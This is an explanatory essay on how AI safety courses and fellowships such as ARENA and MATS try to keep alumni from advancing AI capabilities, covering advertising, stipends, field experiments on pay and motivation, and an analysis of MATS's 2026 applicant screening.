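# How AI safety training programs try to limit capabilities spillover

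## The programs, the worry about spillover, and how to count it

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Several small organizations, many of them dependent on philanthropic grants, run courses and fellowships for people who want to enter the field. Participants learn to train language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude), to work out what happens inside them, and to test them for dangerous abilities. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also want people with these skills, and much of the work they offer is making the next model stronger.

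Capabilities work here means research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more widely sold. Capabilities spillover is the capabilities work that happens because a safety program trained, credentialed or connected someone. If a physicist finishes a safety fellowship and joins a product team at a frontier lab, but had an offer from that team before the fellowship, the fellowship caused little of her capabilities work there. Field-builders, the people and organizations that recruit, train or fund newcomers, have argued about the size of the effect since at least 2022, mostly without numbers.

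### Courses and fellowships

Upskilling programs teach technical skills. One of them, ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), runs in London for about five weeks. Participants can begin with a refresher on neural networks. They then spend a week each on the inner workings of transformers (the architecture of current language models), reinforcement learning (training by reward), evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do or is inclined to do), and a project of their own. ARENA's January 2026 round drew about 370 applications and trained 29 people. For the May and June round, ARENA reports 571 applications, 27 people who started and 26 who finished. The staff acknowledge "teaching skills applicable to both" safety and general AI development, and their first selection criterion is how likely an applicant is to pursue safety instead of general AI development.

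An earlier course of this type was MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp from Redwood Research, a safety research nonprofit in Berkeley. The first run, in January 2022, had 28 participants, and Redwood's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* offered about 40 places for that August, with housing, travel and food paid. OAISI, an AI safety group in Oxford, runs a shorter, two-week bootcamp called ARBOx.

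In a research mentorship program, participants do research under someone established in the field. MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a large example. Applicants apply to a stream, which consists of one or more mentors and the fellows they choose, so the process is a little like applying to a PhD supervisor. The main program takes 10 to 12 weeks, and some fellows then stay on with funding for another 6 to 12 months. The first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*), while the latest has 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). About 2,200 people applied to the latest cohort, so roughly one in eighteen got an offer (MATS, 2026). MATS had 527 alumni when it advertised its autumn 2026 fellowship. Smaller programs work similarly. At LASR Labs in London, teams of three or four write a paper under supervision in 13 weeks.

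Bootcamps and mentorship programs raise the spillover worry in different ways. A bootcamp mostly teaches general engineering skills. A mentorship program tends to take people who are already quite skilled and give them a research record, references and contacts, some of whom work at frontier labs. For example, Anthropic's Alignment Science team hosts MATS fellows.

### The criticisms of 2022 and 2023

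MATS, MLAB and the organizations around them grew quickly in 2022, and some of the people who had helped them grow began to doubt the whole enterprise. The bluntest document from that time is *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Lightcone, the organization behind the discussion forum LessWrong, published it in March 2023, when it closed a shared workspace in Berkeley for people working on existential risk. The workspace had opened in August 2021, and Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used it. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* contains internal messages in which two Lightcone staff, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, explained the decision to close. Lightcone had co-organized the first MLAB and given desks to MATS participants, so Habryka and Pace were partly judging their own work.

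Habryka's argument was roughly that people worried about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and accounted for a large share of progress toward the systems they feared. It seemed to him that telling talented people about the danger had excited them about building such systems more often than it had made them hesitate. A lot of alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) looked to him like capabilities research, and he suspected that researchers found it convenient to present the same work as both. If all this was true, an office that helped everyone in the community also helped capabilities work. He could no longer justify efforts that "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us".

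Pace's complaint was more about who was joining. He thought many newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job among congenial people. One person he interviewed often could not tell whether a newcomer cared about a piece of research or was working out how to get rewarded. Pace wrote that many people had come to MATS for two and a half months, and that it would have been better to choose people by getting to know them in a four-day workshop, then investing more heavily in a smaller number.

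The statement is weak evidence about training programs, because neither man counted where the users of the office went to work. Habryka's main examples are the founding of three companies, all of which predate MATS and MLAB, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. He guessed that safety researchers' work on the technique had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so drawn in investment. He also called himself quite uncertain about the labs and allowed that some of his gloom might come from watching his surroundings turn professional. Still, his examples identify something that a survey of graduates would miss. If one alumnus in five hundred founds a frontier lab, that person may matter more than the other 499. The feedback example also shows how much the definition of capabilities work depends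 on what counts as a "main effect", since the people who developed the technique as safety research would not have classed themselves as doing capabilities work.

Funders have kept paying for growth. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written in 2026 by a staff member at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose grantees include MATS, argues that this sort of capacity-building has been and remains extremely impactful. The disagreement therefore continues among people who have all spent years in the same small field.

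Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, had drawn up remedies early on. He wrote after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the field, and he gave three reasons for admitting only people very likely to go into safety research. Programs use up scarce researchers and support staff whom other projects need. By his estimate about 30% of the money available from donors concerned with the long-term future had gone. And a course like MLAB might help a participant get a capabilities job that he would otherwise not have got, perhaps by enough to outweigh what the course did for safety. His list had five items:

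1. Require everyone in an MLAB-style program to take AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the risks of advanced AI, beforehand.
2. Select people who already have machine learning talent for research programs, as MATS was trying to do, instead of building that talent in engineering courses.
3. Encourage participants to find money and mentors outside the field's usual donors, for example in academia.
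4. Interview applicants to assess their motivations.
5. Pay about 30% less than a technology internship, with slightly less prestige, to put off people who would leave for capabilities work afterwards.

The advice about outside money and mentors addresses his worry about scarce funds and has little to do with spillover. The other items are about who gets in, and the second also covers what a program needs to teach them. Nothing on the list covers what happens after the program, when alumni with new skills have to find jobs.

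In 2023, MATS publicly responded in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* to three criticisms of programs that grow the field fast: they produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, they drive AI hype and progress by encouraging people who end up advancing capabilities, and they dilute the field's thinking with naive or overly deferential newcomers. MATS called all three concerns real and important.

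On jobs, it pointed to alumni who had started organizations that hire, such as Apollo Research and Leap Labs, and said that alumni who returned to academia or industry still counted as successes if they did more safety-relevant work there or picked up skills for a later safety job. On deference, it required each participant to write a research plan naming the threat the project addressed, and it mixed people from different streams in housing and discussion groups. A later reply to the worry about dilution, in *AI safety undervalues founders*, is that funders and second-stage programs such as ARENA and MATS can keep their standards high, and that a larger field would probably do more good even if its average researcher were weaker.

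MATS made several arguments in response to the worry about capabilities spillover. Its typical participant was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject, and it believed that most would have ended up in AI anyway. It recruited mainly through safety channels and put up barriers to entry, including lower pay. MATS also estimated that one more median MATS scholar working on safety is worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and because safety has more easy gains left. It thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers, but argued that the remaining scholars would more than make up for them.

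That ratio is a judgment, and MATS offered no data for it. Head counts from the same period do not yield it either. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers and at least 100,000 people doing machine learning research. One recruit would then enlarge the safety field by a third of a percent and machine learning by a thousandth of a percent, a ratio of more than 300. For OpenAI, the same essay counted about 7 researchers on the scalable alignment team and about 400 people at the company, a ratio of about 57. Drawing a conclusion about value from any of these figures requires a judgment of how much one percent more safety research is worth compared with one percent more capabilities research, which the two sides dispute.

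Comparing medians is also a problem because Habryka's fear concerned a few unusually consequential people, and medians leave such people out of both groups. The median machine learning researcher of 2023 may well have been doing something harmless, but a MATS or ARENA alumnus who goes into capabilities work is unlikely to be typical. The alumnus has just spent months on large language models and, if hired by a frontier lab, works close to the systems that safety researchers worry about most.

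### Added capabilities work per person

Suppose *q* is the chance that someone does capabilities work and *s* is how much that person gets done in such a job. A subscript 1 marks the value with the program and a subscript 0 the value without it. Then

added capabilities work per person = *q*₁ × *s*₁ − *q*₀ × *s*₀

A negative result means that the program reduced the amount of capabilities work. Rearranging the formula separates two effects that pull against each other:

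(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *s*₀ + *q*₁ × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

The term with (*q*₁ − *q*₀) is diversion, the capabilities work that disappears because people chose something else. The term with (*s*₁ − *s*₀) is the extra skill the program gave people who went into capabilities work anyway. *q* covers opportunity as well as inclination. Someone who wanted a frontier lab job but could not get one has a low *q*₀, and a good bootcamp may give them a higher *q*₁.

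This invented example applies the formula to two groups of 100 people. The first group is firmly committed to safety; 5 of them would have done capabilities work without the program, and 4 do after it. The second group is undecided; 60 would have done capabilities work without the program, and 40 do after it. Training raises everyone's skill by 10%, and one unit is the output of one untrained person in a capabilities job. In the last row, the program changes nobody's mind in the undecided group.

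| Group of 100 (invented figures) | In capabilities work without the program | In capabilities work after it | Change in capabilities labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 5 | 4 | 4 × 1.1 − 5 = −0.6 |
| Undecided | 60 | 40 | 40 × 1.1 − 60 = −16 |
| Undecided, nobody diverted | 60 | 60 | 60 × 1.1 − 60 = +6 |

The gross capabilities share is the share of a program's alumni who do capabilities work. It is 4% for the committed group and 40% for the undecided one, but the undecided group's program removed far more capabilities labor. A funder who saw only the gross shares would conclude that this program had failed badly. The funder would want to know the net effect, which is the difference between what alumni do and what the same people would have done without the program. A program can lower its gross share from 40% to 4% just by admitting different people, without changing anyone's career.

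None of this makes undecided applicants a safe bet, as the last row shows. With a 10% gain in skill, a program breaks even when it diverts one in eleven of those who would otherwise have done capabilities work; in the undecided group that means getting the 60 down to about 54 or 55. The more a course teaches, the more people it has to divert. If it raised skill by 50%, it would need to turn away a third of them just to stand still. (ARENA's participants in the round of May and June 2026 guessed that they would have needed about 9.6 weeks to learn the same material alone. For people that able and motivated, part of the gain is a matter of getting there a month or so sooner, which argues for a modest figure.)

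A motivation screen is any selection step intended to admit people likely to work on safety and turn away others. By favoring committed people, it limits both the possible harm and the possible benefit. As long as the program does not make capabilities work more likely, the committed group's total can fall by at most 5 units, if nobody goes into capabilities work, and rise by at most 0.5, if nobody changes course. For the undecided group, the limits are 60 and 6. But if the program's name on a résumé helps people get jobs at frontier labs, and 10 of the 100 committed people end up in capabilities work instead of 5, the result is 10 × 1.1 − 5, or +6, just as bad as the undecided group with nobody diverted.

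Under the formula, two of MATS's 2023 answers suggest different values of *q*₀. MATS said that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, which suggests that *q*₀ was fairly high and the program had capabilities work to prevent. It also said that it attracted people already motivated by catastrophic risk, which suggests that *q*₀ was low, so the program had little capabilities work to prevent but also little reason to worry about spillover. Both answers can be true of the same people, since a doctoral student in machine learning who reads LessWrong may have been heading for safety research from the start. But the two arguments can't simply be added together, and a program that relies on both should give its funders some idea of which describes most of its fellows.

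A full count would also account for who else would have taken each capabilities job, and would add the safety work that alumni produce. Even the short version is hard to calculate. Anyone willing to look up alumni's jobs online can estimate *q*₁, and MATS advertises that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Nobody can observe *q*₀, because it describes careers that did not happen. MATS has asked alumni what they think the program did for them, but it warns in its write-up of the 123 replies that the survey was opt-in and that the answers are the respondents' subjective views, "not a controlled estimate".

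## Advertising, entry requirements and pay

Where a program advertises, what it expects applicants to know already and how much it pays can each discourage people who mainly want an AI career from applying. These measures cost little and spare staff from having to judge applicants' motives, but they are hard to evaluate because nobody surveys the people who never applied.

### Narrow advertising

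In 2023 MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack workspaces, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and on the job boards of AGI Safety Fundamentals and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on high-impact careers. Many people in AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of helping others. People reached this way have probably already met the arguments about AI risk, whereas someone browsing a general technology job board might notice only the chance to spend ten weeks with a researcher from Google DeepMind.

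MATS supported this with a survey that asked people who had filled in the interest form for summer 2023 how they had heard of the program. It received 381 answers and said that its fellows generally came from the safety and effective altruism communities. That result was to be expected given where MATS advertised. The survey also covered everyone who expressed interest, most of whom never became fellows. Having heard of MATS on LessWrong is also a fairly weak sign of what someone will do when a frontier lab offers them a job.

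MATS was already widening its outreach that year. It posted on Twitter, put more effort into student safety groups, and got a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Staff expected this outreach to make the average applicant somewhat weaker, but had not seen a massive influx from these sources when they wrote. The mention by Miles was a modest step, because his viewers have already chosen to watch videos about AI risk. Later outreach went further. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast episode with Kidd, carried a notice inviting "AI builders" to sign up for news of the summer 2026 fellowship. For autumn 2026, MATS said it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, and it welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience. It also told applicants that applying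 takes one to two hours, whereas in 2023 it had listed an application requiring "earnest engagement with complex AI safety questions" among its barriers to entry.

In winter 2023–24, 429 people applied to MATS and it accepted 15% of them, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. The number of applicants has since grown about fivefold and MATS accepts a much smaller share, so it now relies on its selection process rather than its advertising to keep out people with the wrong motives.

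There is a reasonable case for advertising more widely. By 2023 ambitious people already knew that AI was a good career, so a MATS post on Twitter probably added little to the hype. But access to researchers at frontier labs will attract some people who apply for that access, and wide advertising reaches more of them.

Kidd has since argued that the field's caution about growth had drawbacks. His essay *AI safety undervalues founders* cites an influential 2022 memo against "mass movement building" and notes that frontier AI companies went on to grow two- to threefold a year, apparently without suffering from dilution. But the companies' growth doesn't show that a bigger safety field would have restrained them, and it also gives them more vacancies for a program's alumni to fill.

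ARENA has stayed closer to the original approach. It still advertised its January 2026 round in "relatively narrow channels" (the 80,000 Hours job board, established safety Slack channels and its own mailing list) to reach people already somewhat familiar with AI safety. These channels are no longer small, and ARENA's applications have doubled in two rounds, from about 280.

These channels also reach people outside the profession. The January participants included seven software engineers and seven current or recent doctoral students, but only three AI safety researchers, and some participants said they had never before been somewhere they didn't feel alone in their interest in the subject. Still, most were already confident that technical AI safety was the right career for them, with an average rating of 8.3 out of 10 on arrival and 8.7 by the end. The channels only partly explain this confidence,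 because ARENA also selects for motivation. A course whose participants are this confident at the start has few people to divert from capabilities work.

Wide advertising has a different drawback, which concerns the applicants who don't get in. Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, and thinks many rejected applicants would do best to start a computer science PhD or build their skills at a regular technology company. MATS rejected about 2,000 people for summer 2026 alone. If even a few of them build their skills at a company developing AI, the advertising will have helped send people MATS never trained into capabilities work.

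### Required background

Asking applicants to take an introductory safety course can help screen them, because the course takes time and people with a real interest in safety have often done one already. It also teaches the arguments for working on safety, which might change what someone wants to do. MATS required knowledge at the level of AGI Safety Fundamentals in 2023, and pointed out that MLAB had not.

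The reading requirement is probably too light to screen out many applicants. It will deter people who are only mildly curious, but anyone who thinks the fellowship could lead to a job at a frontier lab will be willing to do a few weeks of reading. People disagree about whether the reading itself makes participants less likely to do capabilities work. In a 2025 discussion started by Simon Lermen, who took part in MATS twice, one commenter argued that people who really understood why AI might go badly would be much less likely to do capabilities work at OpenAI. Habryka's impression at Lightcone was closer to the opposite, and neither claim was based on a count. It seems quite possible that the same course makes some people more cautious about AI and others more excited about it, in which case the average effect depends on who takes it.

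MATS has relaxed the requirement over time. By winter 2023–24, according to Rocket and colleagues, the ideal candidate had course-level knowledge, but MATS encouraged people without it to apply anyway. Lermen remembers having to take an online safety course before MATS 4.0, in summer 2023, but not before MATS 8.0. In the later cohort he met some people who seemed never to have thought about existential risk from AI, although he believed that most participants were very concerned. He also thought that deeply convinced participants were the exception in both cohorts. If he is right, the course did little to fill a cohort with such people even when it was compulsory, but this is one participant's impression.

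Lermen's own suggestion was blunter advertising. If the MATS website said outright that AI could kill everyone, people who had only heard that the program looks good on a CV might go elsewhere. Unlike most entry barriers, this would take no time or money from applicants. MATS was then using the line "Launch your career in AI alignment & security", which was unlikely to deter careerists. One commenter replied that general audiences tend to laugh nervously at talk of the worst outcomes, so blunter advertising might also put off useful people.

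Others questioned whether belief in the risk mattered at all. One commenter said that someone can build good tools for safety research out of curiosity or professional pride. Another replied that building more powerful AI would satisfy both motives more easily. The first commenter may well be right about the ten weeks of a fellowship, because a mentor chooses the project. The second has the better argument about what fellows do afterwards, when they no longer have a mentor choosing their work.

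Kidd (2023), one of MATS's leaders, argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that research contributors, who carry out projects, need not be as "value-aligned" as the research leads who choose the projects, so programs can recruit contributors from a larger pool. He added that courses like MLAB and ARENA could run at scale because they need abundant machine learning tutors rather than scarce alignment researchers. A lower bar for contributors makes sense when a team has a good lead, but it raises a concern about spillover because it would apply to people with general engineering skills, which a frontier lab can most easily put to other uses.

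### Paying less than industry

Kidd proposed paying about 30% less than a technology internship, on the assumption that people committed to safety would accept the lower pay and careerists wouldn't. In 2023 MATS said its grants were significantly below what its median fellow could earn in an industry internship, though substantially above comparable academic salaries.

The stipend for summer 2023 was $40 an hour. For the following winter, MATS and AI Safety Support, the organization that paid the grants, cut it to $30, or $4,800 a month. Rocket and colleagues attribute the cut to alumni feedback. The alumni they surveyed would have accepted an average of $2,160 a month, and 35% would have come without a stipend. Among the rest, the average minimum was $3,486. A stipend of $4,800 would have been enough for 85% of the alumni, and the saving paid for about 18 extra places in a cohort of 63.

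This argument is about stretching a budget, not deterring future capabilities researchers. The pay cut increased the number of people MATS trained by 18. If they were as committed as the rest, that was a good use of the money, but a funder shouldn't count the cut as a precaution against spillover just because lower pay also appears on a list of precautions.

A later survey produced a similar result. Of 72 alumni from the first four programs, MATS found that 30% would have taken part without a stipend. (MATS's write-up of that survey gives the summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month, which in the retrospective is the figure for the winter after. At $40 an hour it would have been $6,400.)

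Both surveys asked only people who had attended, and Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that this excluded anyone who stayed away because the stipend was too low. They knew of one person whom the lower rate had deterred. They also asked some alumni why their minimum was so low, and the alumni cited savings, other funding, a job to go back to, and the free housing and food. Most of these reasons concern what a person can afford, so willingness to work for nothing is weaker evidence of motivation than it seems.

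Stipends have hardly changed since. For autumn 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month, along with housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. The labs' own fellowships, which they also use for recruiting, can pay far more. Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, for fellows starting in May and July 2026. Applicants who care a lot about money would presumably apply there first, so MATS's lower stipend may steer them toward better-paid safety fellowships as well as toward industry.

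For a career-minded applicant who can't get into the lab's program, however, the discount is small. Ten weeks at $5,000 a month comes to about $11,500. If an internship would pay enough to make that a 30% cut, the fellow gives up about $5,000, before counting the free housing. If a capabilities job pays $100,000 a year more than the applicant's next-best option, a fellowship that raises the chance of getting that job by five percentage points is worth an expected $5,000 in the first year alone.

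The gap is much wider at the very top. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), who followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million more a year than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Few fellows will ever be in that group, but because they may later earn a lab salary, a small sacrifice during training is a poor test of their character.

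*Who Aligns the Alignment Researchers* estimates how much money a committed person would give up, using the value that people put on their own lives, which it takes to be $6.5 million. A researcher who sees a 5% chance that her work will lower the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points should be willing to pay 0.05 × 0.05 × $6.5 million, or $16,250. If she values her life five times as highly, the figure is $81,250.

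Those odds are very generous, since they imply that each researcher removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk on average, and so 400 researchers could prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe. If the effect were one hundredth as large, the first figure would fall to about $160. Self-preservation therefore can't explain why anyone would turn down a large salary to work on safety. Concern for other people or simply liking the work might explain it, but a person's willingness to accept a stipend doesn't show which of the two motivates them.

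### Experiments on pay and motivation

Governments and charities have the same problem when they recruit for public service, and economists have run field experiments on it. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied a Mexican drive to hire about 350 community development agents. They randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise a salary of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. The lower salary is a quarter less than the higher one, the same proportion as MATS's cut.

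The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on tests of intelligence and personality and no worse on motivation for public service. On this evidence, low pay deters able applicants without attracting more motivated ones. The higher salary also made people more likely to accept an offer, and a 1% rise in pay brought in roughly 2% more workers.

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found something closer to what Kidd expected. She worked with the charity BRAC as it recruited for a new job, village health promoter, in 315 Ugandan villages. Earnings in the job varied, so she could truthfully advertise a low, medium or high figure. Higher figures attracted more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill the post. They also led people to think that the job did less for the community, and discouraged the people who most wanted to help others. The more socially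 motivated recruits later performed better and stayed longer.

When Zambia's government was hiring for a new community health worker post, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, randomly varied the recruitment material across 48 districts to stress either career prospects or service to the community. The job was the same in both cases. The career message attracted applicants who were less socially motivated on average, but this difference appeared only among the less talented applicants. The strongest applicants were as socially motivated as those who saw the service message, and they were the ones hired. Health workers recruited with the career message made 29% more household visits, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25%.

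These results conflict less than they appear to. The Ugandan villagers had never seen the job before, so they used the pay to guess what it was like. Mexican applicants knew roughly what a government post involved, so they inferred little about it from a higher salary. They also reported their motivation in an exam, where anyone who wanted a better-paid job had a reason to sound public-spirited. In Zambia the advertising did make the applicant pool worse, but selection reversed the effect.

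People who read the safety forums know MATS well, so a bigger stipend would probably do little to change their view of it. It might change the view of people its wider advertising now reaches, but that change could also be for the better. One MATS alumnus told Rocket and colleagues that the stipend had shown the program to be serious and not a pastime for recent graduates, though the alumnus would have come unpaid.

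MATS has about eighteen applicants for every place, so, like the Zambian government, it can attract some of the wrong people without harm as long as it doesn't accept them. Selection will keep them out only if it favors motivated people, or if the most talented applicants also tend to be motivated. Talent and motivation did go together in Zambia, but talented health workers there, unlike AI researchers, had no industry offering several times the salary for the same skills.

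The largest gap between these experiments and AI safety is that all three tested recruitment for a job the employer wanted done well, whereas a fellowship lasts a few months and spillover depends on what people do next. The closest evidence on this is Deserranno's finding that motivated recruits stayed longer, and it comes from the experiment in which higher pay did drive such people away. So the Mexican and Zambian results are good reasons to doubt that low pay improves a cohort's work during the program, but they provide little evidence on whether it reduces later departures for frontier labs.

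### Who stays away

Low pay is hardest on people with rent to cover, dependents or debts, however much they care about AI risk. It is also harder on senior people than on students. A doctoral student may get a raise by joining MATS, while an experienced engineer may lose most of their salary. Kidd reports in *AI Safety Fieldbuilding* that the median fellow in MATS 6.0 was a 26-year-old man studying for a master's degree. In 2023 only about 10% of fellows were postdocs, and MATS wanted more. Pay is probably not the only reason there were so few. Moving to Berkeley for ten weeks is also easier at 26, and MATS conceded that it was relying on the safety community to reach senior researchers, which the community did not seem to be doing adequately.

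Lower stipends most deter people with good offers from industry. In winter 2023–24, 21% of MATS fellows said that without the program they might have been working at a technology company outside alignment, and 24% said they might have been doing independent alignment research without a mentor. A lower stipend costs the second group little and may even improve on what they had. It pushes away the first group, including some people whom a good fellowship might have diverted from capabilities work.

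A program could soften this by advertising a modest stipend and offering a supplement, after admission, to fellows who need one. Applicants in Deserranno's study responded to the advertised pay, so the supplement should do less to attract people who come for the money than a higher advertised stipend would. The program would still have to mention the supplement somewhere, or the people who need it would not apply.

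## Screening applicants for safety motivation

Advertising and pay affect who applies, but staff still have to choose among applicants who nearly all write that they care about AI risk. Some of them mean it, some mainly want a job at a frontier lab, and quite a few probably don't know yet whether they would put safety or the job first. Staff have to tell them apart using a few pages of writing, some test scores, and perhaps a reference and a half-hour conversation.

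### ARENA's application, coding test and interview

ARENA puts an applicant's "likelihood to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development" first and technical aptitude, especially in programming, second. For the January 2026 round, ARENA took applications for just under three weeks, gave applicants a coding test in early November 2025 and held interviews later that month. It picked 34 people, nine of whom could not come, and added four who had impressed staff in earlier rounds.

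The written application can show what someone has already done about AI safety, such as a course, a paper or a side project. Staff can check that the applicant did this work, but not the reasons they give for doing it. The coding test resembles the programming puzzles on Leetcode, a website people use to practice for technology job interviews, and it measures only technical skill. If anything, the test makes screening for motivation more important, because the people who pass are the ones a frontier lab would most like to hire.

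The remaining way to test motivation is the interview, where applicants can be asked what other jobs they have applied for, what they would do if they found no safety job within six months, or which well-known safety research they consider a waste of time. Someone who has thought seriously about the field will usually have an answer to the last question, and that answer is harder to rehearse than a statement of concern. But interviewers also warm to people who talk as they do, so an outsider who has read little but fully intends to change careers may come across worse than a fluent insider. ARENA's account of its selection includes neither the interview questions nor the weight of each criterion, so it is hard to know how often the first criterion decides whether an applicant gets in.

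For its spring 2025 round, ARENA placed high value on applicants who could demonstrate "substantial engagement with technical AI safety". The 28 participants included eight alignment researchers and four people with published safety work. By the end of the course, eight participants had firm offers to start or continue full-time safety work, and most of them had those offers before they arrived. Training a group like this carries relatively little risk of spillover. The January 2026 cohort had more software engineers hoping to leave conventional jobs. They can fall back on engineering, and the course improves the engineering skills that AI companies need, so misjudging their motives would do more harm.

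### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS's process is easier to examine, because someone has posted a detailed analysis of it on a site separate from MATS's main one. The overview is dated 10 May 2026 and unsigned. The analysis is probably an internal working paper, since whoever wrote it had anonymized applications from five cohorts, mentors' evaluations of fellows and plans for the autumn 2026 round, which an outsider would be unlikely to have. Its numbers of fellows and mentors also match those on MATS's own website. Its recommendations may or may not have become MATS policy, and its pages are sometimes inconsistent with each other.

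Until recently, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants, but for summer 2026 MATS did much of the sorting centrally. Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more research tracks. MATS then used a language model to reject applications that clearly fell short of a minimum standard. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,991 of 2,203 applicants passed. The model also gave a recommendation for every pairing of applicant and stream, from "strong advance" to "strong reject". Streams later saw these recommendations but made their own decisions, according to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*.

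A language model next graded the remaining applications against rubrics. About three quarters of applicants had chosen the empirical track, in which fellows run experiments on AI models. The formula for that track was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was weighted 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Research skills counted in full if the applicant's experience closely matched the streams they wanted, at 85% if it was adjacent and at 60% if it was distant. The formula has no term for motivation, although this step removed 1,187 people, the largest cut in the process.

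The remaining 804 applicants chose streams and answered each stream's questions. Depending on the stream, MATS also used reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. Streams looked more closely at 519 applicants, for instance by inviting them to a work test, and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waitlist.

So for most applicants, motivation counted in the opening form and then again only if a mentor chose to weigh it. Mentors want different things. MATS's description of its autumn 2026 empirical track says that "mission alignment matters" and that fellows should be able to explain why a line of work reduces risk from frontier AI, not just whether it will produce a publication. On the same page, a group of mentors asks for strong machine learning engineering skills and a background in technical research. Another mentor, who works on security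 and benchmarks, would like fellows whose interests are as far as possible from those typical of San Francisco, and so presumably wouldn't be impressed by applicants who had learned to say the right things about AI risk.

### The risk-ordering score

The summer 2026 form tried to measure motivation in three ways. Applicants ranked a list of AI risks, and MATS scored from 0 to 100 how closely their ranking matched a reference ranking. They also ticked which kinds of safety activity they had taken part in, such as a structured course or a research program, and wrote how long they had been involved in AI safety.

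MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tests whether applicants whom a stream later ranked scored higher on any of these measures. It uses the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, counting ties as half. A useless measure gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The table gives each AUC with its 95% confidence interval. "Invited" refers to the larger group of applicants in whom a stream took a closer interest.

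| Measure | Applicants | AUC for being ranked | AUC for being invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ordering, everyone | 2,199 | 0.646 (0.607–0.688) | 0.586 (0.558–0.613) |
| Risk ordering, final stage | 791 | 0.612 (0.562–0.661) | 0.553 (0.514–0.592) |
| Count of past safety activities, everyone | 2,203 | 0.525 (0.501–0.547) | 0.526 (0.510–0.541) |
| Count of past safety activities, final stage | 791 | 0.518 (0.494–0.542) | 0.512 (0.492–0.534) |
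| Years of involvement, everyone | 1,235 | 0.597 (0.549–0.646) | 0.560 (0.525–0.595) |
| Years of involvement, final stage | 470 | 0.573 (0.510–0.632) | 0.510 (0.461–0.566) |

The risk-ordering score did best. When a stream ranked one applicant in a pair and not the other, the ranked applicant had the higher score in about 65 of 100 pairs. For comparison, the rubric score reached 0.82 among all applicants and 0.68 in the final stage. The risk-ordering result looks more striking when applicants are divided into fifths by that score.

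| Fifth | Applicants | Average score | Ranked | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% | 18.5% |
| Middle | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% | 26.1% |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% | 26.9% |
| Highest | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% | 30.7% |

Streams were four times as likely to rank applicants from the highest-scoring fifth as from the lowest. But they did not rank 85% of the highest fifth, and they ranked about 17 people from the lowest. The two lowest fifths supplied about 40 of the 189 ranked applicants, so if MATS had used the score to reject those two fifths at the outset, it would have lost roughly a fifth of the people its mentors wanted.

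The author concludes that the score does most of its work before the final stage and adds little afterwards. That seems too strong. The AUC falls from 0.646 to 0.612, so about three quarters of its advantage over a coin toss remains, and the two intervals overlap. (The analysis calls the 791 people in this group empirical applicants, while the page on stages counts only 638 of those in the final stage. The group probably includes people from other tracks.)

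The count of past activities was almost useless. It treats a short course and a year of research as equal, and people can take many courses without caring much about the subject. The form also mixed up its follow-up questions. Ticking "research program" opened the questions about courses, and vice versa, so MATS could not rely on the details of what many applicants had done. Years of involvement did somewhat better, but just over half of applicants gave a usable answer. The author recommends keeping the risk-ordering question as a quick screen and asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed instead of having them tick boxes.

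These results cover only which applicants mentors chose, which is weak evidence of what those people will do in three years. Streams may have liked high scorers because they were committed, or because they were experienced, since people with experience in safety research tend to know how safety researchers rank the risks. The second explanation fits the process rather well. The biggest cut came from a rubric that, at least for the empirical track, rewarded relevant experience but did not score motivation. If low scorers fared badly at that stage, something other than their motives probably explains much of it.

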